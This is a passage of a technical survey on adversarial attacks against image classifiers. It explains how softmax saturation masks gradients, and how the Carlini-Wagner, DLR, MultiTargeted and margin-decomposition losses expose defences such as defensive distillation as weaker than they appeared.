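The network of Atzmon and colleagues had such large logits because nothing in its training discouraged them. Its loss for a training image $x$ with label $y$ was, up to a weighting factor,

$$\max\{0,\; \varepsilon - s \cdot d(x, S_y)\}.$$

Here $S_y$ is the decision boundary of class $y$, $d$ measures how far the image is from it, and $s$ is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly and $-1$ if it does not. Training pushes the boundary away from images on the correct side and pulls it towards those on the wrong side. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 does not move the boundaries or change $s$, so the loss stays the same. The loss therefore does not constrain the scale of the logits, which depends on the initialisation and the path training took.

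Cross-entropy does depend on the scale, because it treats the softmax outputs as probabilities and heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a two-class network gets a share $q$ of its training images wrong, and all its margins have the same size, positive when it is right and negative when it is wrong. Its average cross-entropy is lowest when that size is

$$m = \log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

With a 10% error rate the best margin is 2.2, and with 1% it is 4.6. A margin of 110 would be best only with about one error in $10^{48}$ images. Other losses may also limit the logits. For example, a squared-error loss with targets of 0 and 1 keeps them close to those values, so the softmax is far from saturated. But if the loss ignores the scale of the logits or rewards large ones, or if the learning rule uses no loss, the softmax is applied to scores that were not trained to be log-probabilities.

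Cross-entropy does not always keep the logits small. If $q$ is zero, the best margin is infinite, so training can keep lowering the loss by making the logits larger. In practice margins vary, so a network can make a few errors close to the boundary while its margins on easy images grow very large. Adversarial training probably keeps the logits small because the network still misclassifies many of the attacked training images. Defensive distillation produces large logits even though it trains with cross-entropy.

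### Zero gradients on ballot images

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found saturated networks that nobody had tried to defend. Their models classify 40-by-50-pixel scans of bubbles on US ballots as marked or unmarked. This task is easy when the bubbles are either empty or fully filled, and after standard training nearly all of the models classified at least 99.9% of such images correctly.

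The input gradient was measured at the first step of PGD on images of 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. For a ResNet-20 (a 20-layer image network) trained only on clear bubbles, the gradient's largest entry was exactly zero on all 1,000 images. For a small three-layer network, it was exactly zero on all 500 marked bubbles and none of the blank ones. A linear support vector machine had no zero gradients. On the images where the gradient was zero, the networks gave one class a probability of exactly 1.

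Mahmood and colleagues traced the zero gradients to the softmax by working through the last layer by hand for two similar images. For the first image, the ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and $-48.6$, a gap of 97.8. The second probability should have been about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, but it came out as zero, as some hardware rounds numbers that small to zero. For the other image, the logits were 18.5 and $-18.1$, the second probability was $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$, and the gradient was not zero. They also suspect the shorter number format that Nvidia chips use to speed up convolutions. That format has fewer digits but the same range of exponents, so it is unlikely to cause much underflow by itself.

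They then attacked the models with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically. They ran it once with cross-entropy as the loss and once with the difference between the two logits. A scale-free loss from AutoAttack reduces to this difference when there are only two classes. In the table, "mixed" training data includes ambiguous marks as well as clear ones.

| Network and training data | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
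|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, mixed | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, mixed | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Logit difference | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

A limit of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so a marked bubble can become a blank one. True robust accuracy at that limit is zero for any classifier that gives each answer for at least one image, so the 100% in the first row cannot be right. The cross-entropy results for the other two networks also rise at some point as the limit grows, which true robust accuracy cannot do because a larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does. On VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, the attack fooled the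 classifier on every image at 64/255 but failed on 45.3% of them at a larger limit.

At small perturbation limits, a network can be hard to fool even when the cross-entropy attack fails because its gradient is zero. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles kept 100% accuracy at 8/255 under both cross-entropy and the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack. The cross-entropy result was poor evidence of robustness, since accuracy would have stayed at 100% under that attack even if the network were easy to fool. For the support vector machine and the two transformer models, the two losses gave nearly the same results at most limits.

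### Saturation inside the network

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) produced saturation on purpose. Inspired by how branches of nerve cells process signals, they trained networks whose units operate where their response is nearly flat. They reported state-of-the-art resistance to gradient-based attacks on handwritten digits without training on adversarial examples.

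In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) rebuilt the method with two small three-layer networks, one with sigmoid units, whose output levels off at 0 and 1, and one with ReLU units. A penalty during training pushed the hidden units into their flat regions. Brendel and Bethge attacked each network with ordinary FGSM and then with a version that computes the gradient more stably.

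| Saturated network | No attack | Ordinary FGSM | Stabilised FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. On 97.9% of the images every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. FGSM succeeded on 62% of the images that had any gradient left. The apparent protection was a numerical artefact, at least in these networks. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and could not rule out that Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks behaved differently.

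The two networks needed different repairs. In the ReLU network the softmax had saturated, so Brendel and Bethge scaled down the output layer's activations while computing the gradient. This is the same as dividing the logits, and it acts on $\nabla_z L$. In the sigmoid network they had to reduce the gain of the hidden units, which sets how steeply each unit responds to its input. The units' outputs stayed close to 0 and 1, but their slopes became large enough to compute. The original network misclassified nearly all of the images produced this way.

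Flat hidden units make $J_f$ vanish, regardless of the loss. This could also explain why Nayebi and Ganguli's networks withstood targeted attacks, since a saturated softmax would not stop those attacks at the first step.

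## The Carlini-Wagner loss and why it restores the signal

An attack can avoid a saturated softmax by computing its loss from the logits. Carlini and Wagner did this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Their attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong class, with no fixed limit on the perturbation's size.

### Distance plus a penalty

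The task is to make the change $\delta$ as small as possible while the classifier outputs the target class $t$ and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Gradient descent can't use the condition on the output directly, because a classifier either outputs $t$ or does not. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with an objective $f$ that is positive until the attack succeeds and at most zero afterwards. The attack then minimises

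$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta).$$

The first term is the squared Euclidean distance, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of the objective against it. The objective they preferred is

$$f = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

The inner difference is the lead of the strongest other class over the target. The confidence parameter $\kappa \ge 0$ sets how far ahead the target must be before the objective stops falling. The untargeted form, which *EAD* (2017) writes out, is

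$$f = \max\left(z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i,\; -\kappa\right) = \max(m, -\kappa),$$

which is the margin with a floor. In the code for one version of the attack, *l0 attack*, switching between the two forms only means swapping the two logits, and the required lead is 0.01.

Once $f$ reaches its floor, its gradient is zero and only the distance term acts, pulling the image back towards the original. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) identifies this as the advantage over L-BFGS, an older attack with a similar formula that uses cross-entropy. With $\kappa = 0$, the search ends right at the decision boundary, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a slight further change there may undo the misclassification.

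On the four-pixel model, with B as the target and $\kappa = 0$, the objective is $3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - x_4$ while A leads and zero after that. For small $c$, the minimum is at $\delta = -\tfrac{c}{2}(3, -2, 1, -1)$, which leaves a margin of $0.5 - 7.5c$, so the attack does not reach the boundary if $c$ is below 1/15. At 1/15 it makes A and B tie by changing the pixels by $-0.1$, $0.067$, $-0.033$ and $0.033$. The Euclidean length of this change is 0.129, compared with 0.2 for the FGSM image, and no shorter change reaches the boundary. With $\kappa = 0.2$ and a large enough $c$, the attack would continue until B led by 0.2, which takes a change of length 0.181.

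### Choosing c and keeping pixels valid

If $c$ is too small, the image keeps its correct label, and if it is too large, the search ends farther from the original image than necessary, because the first steps reduce $f$ as fast as possible regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest $c$ that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps of the optimiser Adam in each. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. It always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but with larger changes to the image. In 70% of cases, the smallest working $c$ gave a distance within 5% of the best found for any $c$, and in 98% the distance was within 30%. Multiplying all the logits by a constant makes the search settle on a $c$ smaller by the same factor, so the resulting image is the same.

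To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack optimises a new variable $w$, which can take any value, and sets

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w_i + 1).$$

Since $\tanh$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, every $w$ gives a valid image. The alternative, clipping the image after each step, can work badly with optimisers that carry momentum between steps, because they do not account for the change that clipping makes. The substitution can also shrink gradients, as softmax saturation does, though less severely. The derivative of a pixel value $v$ with respect to $w$ is $2v(1-v)$, which is 0.5 for mid-grey but only 0.02 at $v = 0.01$, so pixels close to black or white change slowly. The choice made little difference in practice. With the preferred objective and random targets on MNIST, the average distortion was 3.47 with the substitution and 3.41 with clipping after each step.

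### A gradient that does not fade

Before the objective reaches its floor, its gradient with respect to the logits has two nonzero entries. In the untargeted form they are $+1$ for the true class and $-1$ for its closest rival. The margin does not appear in them, so the cases that defeated cross-entropy now look like this:

| Margin | Entries under cross-entropy (two classes) | Entries under the CW loss |
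|---|---|---|
| 5 | $\pm 0.0067$ | $\pm 1$ |
| 20 | $\pm 2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $\pm 1$ |
| 110 | 0 | $\pm 1$ |

If the weights are around 1, a raw step of size 1/255 with the CW loss moves a pixel by about one level at all three margins. With cross-entropy, the same change at a margin of 20 required a step size of about two million. Signed descent also works again. When the four-pixel model's logits are multiplied by 40 or by 220, the input gradient of the CW loss is a positive multiple of $(3, -2, 1, -1)$, and one signed descent step gives the original adversarial image, $(0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.7)$.

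The two losses differ in more than size. Let $q$ be the network's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescaled to add up to 1, and let $r$ be the closest rival. An attack that raises cross-entropy follows

$$\nabla_z L = (1-p_y)\,(q - \mathbf{1}_y),$$

while an attack that lowers the margin follows $\mathbf{1}_r - \mathbf{1}_y$. The CW loss drops the factor $1-p_y$, which vanishes when the softmax saturates. It also puts all the weight on the closest rival instead of spreading it over the wrong classes.

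With two classes there is only one rival class, so the second difference disappears and, in exact arithmetic, signed PGD would take the same steps under either loss. The large gaps between the losses on the two-class ballot networks must therefore have come almost entirely from rounding. With more classes, the CW loss may also improve an attack because its gradient points in a different direction, so an improvement doesn't by itself show that the softmax had saturated.

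On a confidently classified image, cross-entropy gives nearly the same pair of entries if the attacker targets the runner-up class. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, tried this on undefended networks. They first ran an untargeted attack, and where it failed they ran it again with the second most likely class as the target. On a small CIFAR-10 network with $\varepsilon = 4/255$, this lowered accuracy from 28.66% to 9.93% under FGSM and from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD. The PGD comparison is fairer because its baseline got as many random starts as the two attacks together.

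Lee and Chandrakasan also found that the effect was weaker in a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The second attack lowered accuracy under FGSM by 4.48 points with weight decay and by 8.71 points without it. This fits the logit-size explanation, since smaller weights tend to give smaller margins.

### Seven candidate objectives

Carlini and Wagner chose their objective by comparing seven candidates on MNIST, some built from the probabilities and some from the logits. Two of the candidates use softplus, $\log(1+e^a)$, a smooth version of $\max(a, 0)$. The table gives the results with the $\tanh$ substitution.

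| Objective | Average distortion, random target | Success, random target | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$: cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| $f_2$: probability gap, floor at zero | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| $f_3$: probability gap, softplus | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| $f_4$: target's shortfall from a probability of 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
| $f_5$: logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
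| $f_6$: logit gap, floor at zero | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
| $f_7$: logit gap, softplus | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

The average distortion includes only successful attacks. The low figures for $f_2$ and $f_3$ are therefore misleading, because they leave out the images on which those objectives failed. Among the four objectives that always succeeded, cross-entropy produced the most distortion, 25% more than $f_6$.

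Carlini and Wagner explain that no single $c$ suits cross-entropy or $f_4$ for the whole search. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit changes almost linearly (the correlation was above 0.9), so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. The attack needs a very large $c$ to leave the original image, but once the slope increases, the same $c$ makes the distance term negligible. They measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of about 500,000. The average $c$ for $f_4$ was a million. The logit gap has a roughly constant slope along the line, so one $c$ can work throughout.

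This argument works well for $f_4$, but less well for targeted cross-entropy, whose gradient is strong at the start. The printed formula for $f_1$ also has the wrong sign for a targeted attack, and the one for $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. If $f_5$ was meant to be $-\log(2p_t)$, it is targeted cross-entropy minus a constant, and its distortion was only 3% above that of $f_6$. With two classes, $f_7$ is also targeted cross-entropy minus a constant. The comparison is strong evidence against objectives that use bare probabilities, which failed on about half of the random targets, but much weaker evidence against targeted cross-entropy on a network with logits of ordinary size.

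### The full attack and PGD with the CW loss

Later papers often use "CW" for a different attack, which keeps PGD's steps and perturbation limit and changes only its loss. Xu and colleagues call it PGDCW and define its loss as

$$-z_y + \max_{i \ne y} z_i.$$

This is the margin with its sign reversed, so that PGD can raise it. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) gives the same formula under the name "CW loss". Neither version has the floor at $-\kappa$. PGD does not minimise a distance, so continuing to raise the loss after the classifier has made an error does no harm.

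| | Full Carlini-Wagner attack | PGD with the CW loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance | Target class and $\kappa$ | Perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ |
| Result | Distance to the closest example found | Accuracy within the limit |
| Usual distance | Euclidean | $\ell_\infty$ |
| Steps | Adam, with a search for $c$ | Signed steps, each projected into the box |
| Gradient computations per image | Up to 200,000 | Often 20 to 100 |

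An image can be far from the boundary in Euclidean distance but close to it in $\ell_\infty$ distance, because many tiny pixel changes add up to a large Euclidean distance. We may therefore learn little about one attack from a result for the other.

Carlini and Wagner also built an $\ell_\infty$ version of the full attack. Minimising the largest pixel change directly worked badly because the gradient penalises only one pixel at a time, so the search swung back and forth between pixels. They instead penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by 10% after each success. On undefended networks, this version was only slightly better than repeated signed steps on cross-entropy. For random targets on CIFAR-10, both attacks succeeded 100% of the time, with an average largest pixel change of 0.013 for the new attack and 0.014 for the signed steps.

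### Defensive distillation

The new attacks made a much larger difference against defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, had introduced. Distillation was originally a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. The defensive version uses two networks of the same size and a softmax with a temperature $T$:

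$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender trains the first network at a high temperature on the ordinary labels, then records the probabilities it gives for each training image. These "soft labels" might give an untidy 7 a 60% chance of being a 7 and a 40% chance of being a 1. The defender trains the second network on the soft labels at the same temperature, sets its temperature back to 1, and deploys it.

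Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. It uses the network's derivatives to pick pixels that make the target class more likely and the others less likely. For each network they made 900 attempts, with up to 112 changed pixel values in each. The success rate fell steeply as the training temperature rose:

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
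|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 points. In a follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ succeeded on 88.03% of MNIST images without the defence and on fewer than 1.5% with it at $T = 100$.

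Papernot and colleagues believed that distillation had made the network smoother. They showed that raising $T$ shrinks the derivatives of the softmax outputs if the logits stay the same, and they expected this benefit to survive the return to $T = 1$ because the weights do not change. But the network learned its logits while they were being divided by $T$, and deployment removes the division. For a two-class network to give the right class a probability of 75% at $T = 100$, its logits must differ by about 110. At $T = 1$ they still differ by 110, so the probability is practically 1 and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero.

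Their own measurements fit this account. On the CIFAR-10 network distilled at $T = 100$, the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ on 7,908 of 10,000 test images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. At $T = 20$, the network's confidence averaged 81.06% over the test set, with errors counted as zero. It classified 81.39% of the images correctly, so its mean confidence on those images must have been about 99.6%. Carlini and Wagner later measured the logits directly on MNIST and found that the sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at $T = 100$.

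### Why the earlier attacks failed, and how the new ones succeeded

L-BFGS and the version of JSMA used in the original tests both relied on the softmax outputs, whose gradient was almost always zero in 32-bit arithmetic. L-BFGS worked again when Carlini and Wagner ran it with their logit objective, and they note that dividing the logits by $T$ would also restore its gradient.

The original form of JSMA uses the logits and still failed, so avoiding the softmax is not enough. JSMA adds up the changes in all the other classes' logits, even those of classes with no chance of being predicted. It can therefore reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 because the same pixel raises the least likely class's logit by 15. Carlini and Wagner argue that larger logits magnify this weakness. This cannot be the full explanation, because multiplying every logit by the same constant does not change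 which pixels JSMA selects. Distillation must also have changed the logits relative to one another. The CW objective is less affected by this problem because it uses only the target's logit and the largest logit among the other classes.

The vanishing gradient only partly explains why FGSM failed against distillation. Dividing the logits by $T$ restored the gradient to a normal size, but distillation still resisted FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Evidently, a gradient of normal size was not enough for an attack that takes a single long step.

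Carlini and Wagner had already broken the defence with a smaller change to JSMA, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax and took the gradient of the resulting probabilities. They also replaced JSMA's product of two effects with a difference, and chose one pixel at a time instead of two. On MNIST at $T = 100$, the modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels on average. The distilled network was therefore no harder to fool, although they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

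The full Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on every image, on both datasets and for all three distance measures, though the distances were somewhat larger on the distilled networks. With random targets on CIFAR-10, the average largest pixel change rose from 0.013 on the ordinary network to 0.023 on the distilled one, or from about 3 to 6 levels out of 255. On MNIST it rose from 0.16 to 0.18. Distillation may therefore have added a little robustness, but a higher temperature did not add more. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation ($-0.05$) between temperature and the Euclidean distance to the adversarial examples. Against JSMA, raising the temperature over the same range had seemed to make the network almost immune.

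Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, using $\kappa$ to make that network more confident in the wrong answer, and tried them on the distilled one. Nearly all of them worked at $\kappa = 40$, whereas $\kappa = 20$ was enough for examples to transfer between two ordinary networks. This result is useful evidence because faults in the distilled network's gradients could not have affected it.

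Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that their defence had masked gradients. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and trains the second network to assign suspicious inputs to an extra "outlier" class. Attacks using the defended network's own gradients succeeded about as often as attacks transferred from other networks, which suggests less masking. However, Papernot and McDaniel tested the revised defence only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary.

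Temperature still produces misleading results. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) found that networks trained at high temperatures resisted untargeted PGD but not targeted attacks. It attributes the apparent robustness to the untargeted gradient pointing towards all the wrong classes at once, which is an effect of the weights $q$ more than of the vanishing factor $1-p_y$. In its adversarial training experiments on CIFAR-10, raising the temperature from 1 to 70 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 42.63% to 49.16%. A targeted attack or the CW loss would better test whether that gain is real.

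### What the loss leaves unchanged

In the chain-rule product, the CW loss replaces only $\nabla_z L$, the factor between the loss and the logits. The attack still multiplies this factor by $J_f$ and $J_g$. If the four-pixel model has a rounding step in front of it, the entries of $\nabla_z L$ for A and B are $+1$ and $-1$, but the input gradient is zero because the derivative of the rounding step is zero. In the saturated sigmoid network that Brendel and Bethge built, the slopes of the hidden layers are too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so most of the gradient is lost before it reaches the pixels. Random steps also remain a problem because each draw gives a different $J_f$ or $J_g$.

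The CW loss also assumes that the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Some networks instead predict the class whose code vector is nearest to their output. For these, *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (2018) replaces the logits in the loss with distances. The new loss is the distance from the output to the target class's code minus the smallest distance to any other class's code, with negative values set to zero.

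## When changing the loss does not help

On most networks, PGD works about equally well with cross-entropy and the CW loss. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* compares the two, using Auto-PGD, on 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness. The CW loss lowered accuracy further on 15 of them, and cross-entropy was stronger on the other four, by about 1 percentage point at most. The median gain from the CW loss over all 19 was only 1.7 points. Its one large gain was on a network with very large logits, where accuracy fell to 0.10% with the CW loss and 19.12% with cross-entropy.

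### The DLR loss

The CW loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 multiplies the loss and its input gradient by 1,000 too. This changes the length of a raw step. It has no effect on a signed step unless the gradient becomes too small or too large for the computer to store. Croce and Hein removed the dependence with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

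$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the largest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third-largest. A constant that multiplies every logit cancels between the numerator and denominator. If the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 4 and 2, the DLR loss is $-6/8 = -0.75$. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves the DLR loss at $-0.75$ but changes the CW loss from $-6$ to $-6{,}000$.

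The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. Let $r$ be the margin divided by the gap. While the model still classifies the input correctly, the entries of $\nabla_z L$ are proportional to $-(1-r)$ for the true class, $+1$ for the runner-up and $-r$ for the third class. In this example $r = 0.75$, so these values are $-0.25$, $1$ and $-0.75$, and the attack pushes the third logit down three times as hard as the true class's. If the second and third logits are equal, the true class's entry is zero.

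Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with each loss on 43 networks. Average accuracy was 54.00% under cross-entropy, 49.46% under the CW loss and 48.53% under DLR. On individual networks, the CW loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger. DLR's main advantage is that it avoids rare, severe failures. In *Exploring Misclassifications*, the CW loss was stronger than DLR on 16 of the 19 networks, by at most 1.1 points, but on one network it left 47.78% accuracy, compared with 21.33% for DLR.

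That network, by Jin and Rinard, has logits close to zero, so its softmax gives every class a similar probability. Rescaling the logits before the softmax cut accuracy under the cross-entropy attack from 52.34% to 18.29%. Small logits do not explain why the CW loss failed, though, because it uses no softmax and the attack takes signed steps. DLR probably did better there because its gradient points in a different direction.

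With two classes there is no third logit, so the DLR loss is undefined. Using the second logit instead would make the denominator equal to the size of the margin, so the loss would be $-1$ and its gradient zero for every correctly classified image. Mahmood and colleagues replaced DLR with the difference between the two logits for their two-class ballot networks. They describe this loss as an untargeted version of the CW loss. It is not scale-invariant, but that matters little when the attack uses only the sign of the gradient.

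Xu and colleagues propose a scale-free loss that also works with two classes. It applies cross-entropy to the cosines of the angles between the network's last features and each class's weight vector. The cosines stay between $-1$ and $1$, so the softmax cannot saturate. However, the loss leaves out the lengths of the weight vectors and the biases, which also affect the logits, so increasing the loss does not always reduce the margin.

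### The missing sign

A large advantage for the CW loss can also come from a badly coded attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found such a case in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, a defence by Hu and colleagues (2019). The defence rejects an input as adversarial if random noise changes the network's output too much, or if gradient descent needs too many steps to change the predicted class.

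In the defence's own evaluation, with a perturbation limit of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss. Success rates with the two losses usually differ by a few points at most, so the evaluators read the code. They found that the defence's implementation of PGD added the raw gradient to the image, without taking its sign or otherwise normalising it.

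They attribute the gap to the size of the gradients. The cross-entropy gradient was often $10^{-5}$ or smaller when the network was confident, and as large as 1 when the top two classes were almost tied. A step size that suits the larger gradient is 100,000 times too small for the smaller one. The gradient of the margin loss tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten, so one step size can work throughout. Taking the sign of the gradient would have made the step length constant under either loss.

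Hu and colleagues told the evaluators that they left out the sign on purpose. The omission also affected the defence, because the detector counts steps of the same unsigned PGD to judge how far an input is from the decision boundary. An input that the model classifies confidently needs many steps because the steps are tiny, even if the boundary is close. *On Adaptive Attacks* concludes that the defence would probably have worked better with signed steps.

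### Attacking the wrong rival

At each step, the CW loss depends only on the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring other class. The attack may be unable to raise that other class's score above the true class's, even though it could do so for a class that currently scores lower.

Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by $\delta$, between $-1$ and $1$. The true class is A, and the other classes trail it by amounts that depend on $\delta$:

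$$z_B - z_A = -0.4 + 0.3\delta, \qquad z_C - z_A = -0.5 - 0.8\delta.$$

At $\delta = 0$, B is the closest rival, so the CW attack increases $\delta$. It ends at $\delta = 1$, where B is still 0.1 behind, and misses $\delta = -1$, where C leads by 0.3. A random start succeeds only 45% of the time, when it lands below about $-0.09$, where C is the closest rival. In this example, cross-entropy moves in the right direction from 90% of starting points because it also gives some weight to C. In a deep network the closest rival can also change from step to step, which wastes the steps spent on the previous rival.

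*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem by attacking every wrong class in turn. Each run of its MultiTargeted attack raises $z_t - z_y$ for one fixed target $t$. If the network is linear within the permitted box, each difference is linear too, so gradient ascent reaches its maximum from any starting point. The largest of these maxima gives the strongest possible attack. PGD on cross-entropy or the margin is not guaranteed to find it, because both losses can have several peaks at the edges of the box.

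Gowal and colleagues checked this on a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input. When an adversarial example existed, PGD with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time, and MultiTargeted always found one. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, PGD's success rate fell to 92.39%. A robust classifier tends to have few reachable wrong classes, so PGD could fail more often on good defences.

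The gains on real networks were smaller. The table gives the accuracy remaining after each attack, where every attack used the same number of gradient computations. The PGD column uses the best of many settings, including the choice of loss. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Network | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
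| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% |

The argument depends on the network being close to linear around each image. This is true of the CIFAR-10 networks but not the MNIST network, where using the extra runs for random starts worked better. On ImageNet, a network with added denoising layers looked more robust than the standard version under PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

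Attacking every class takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. *Exploring Misclassifications* suggests a loss called Jitter that needs less. It adds random noise to the rescaled softmax outputs so that the attack varies its direction. On Jin and Rinard's network, the noise alone lowered accuracy from 18.13% to 7.54%. Jitter was the strongest of the four losses on all 19 networks, but it beat the next best by at most 2.3 points on the 18 networks other than Jin and Rinard's.

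Fixed targets also make it easier to write a loss that matches the attacker's goal. *On Adaptive Attacks* examined a defence that has one detector per class and predicts the class whose detector scores highest. The original attack raised the highest score among the wrong detectors, but it could do this by raising every score equally, which left the prediction unchanged. Attacking each class in turn, with a loss that required the target's detector to score highest, cut robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

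### Imbalanced gradients

Even with the right rival, the CW loss can misdirect an attack. Its gradient is the sum of two terms, one that raises the rival's logit and one that lowers the true class's. If the terms point in opposite directions, the attack follows the larger one, even if it doesn't lead to an adversarial example. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) found this in several defences in *Imbalanced Gradients*.

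For a small example, let a pixel value $x$ start at 0 and range from $-2$ to $2$, with logits

$$z_A = 0.5 - 0.2\tanh(5x), \qquad z_B = -0.5x,$$

where A is correct. At the start, lowering $z_A$ calls for a larger $x$, with a slope of 1. Raising $z_B$ calls for a smaller $x$, with a slope of only 0.5. The CW attack therefore increases $x$, but $z_A$ soon flattens out, and with small steps the attack stops near $x = 0.18$ with a margin of 0.45. Raising $z_B$ alone takes $x$ to $-2$, where $z_A = 0.7$ and $z_B = 1$, so the classifier outputs B. The successful attack raises the true class's logit as well, which Ma and colleagues also saw on a real network.

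Their margin decomposition attack optimises one of the two terms for the first 20 steps and the full margin for the remaining 80, alternating between the terms across restarts. They tested it on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation limit of 8/255. On six of them, it lowered accuracy by over 2 points more than the best of four other untargeted attacks. The table shows the four networks with the largest gaps between PGD and AutoAttack, with TRADES for comparison.

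| Training method | Cross-entropy | CW loss | DLR | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 52.87% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature Scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 51.82% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 61.50% | 46.36% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible | 60.61% | 60.68% | 50.54% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 55.07% | 53.66% | 52.74% | 52.54% |

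The CW loss did not improve on cross-entropy for any of these networks. More restarts hardly helped. On the Adversarial Interpolation network, accuracy was still 70.70% after 100 restarts of 400 steps each. Gomes had found a similar gap between PGD and AutoAttack for this training method, and imbalanced gradients probably explain much of it.

Ma and colleagues attribute several of these cases to label smoothing. It trains the network to give all the wrong classes similar scores, so their logits respond weakly to the input and the true class's term dominates the gradient. Adding label smoothing to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under the margin decomposition attack barely changed (44.70% and 44.54%).

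This may also explain why DLR did so much better than the CW loss. When the wrong classes have similar logits, $r$ is close to 1, and DLR gives the true class's logit almost no weight, so its term no longer dominates. DLR then raises the runner-up's logit and lowers the third class's logit about equally.

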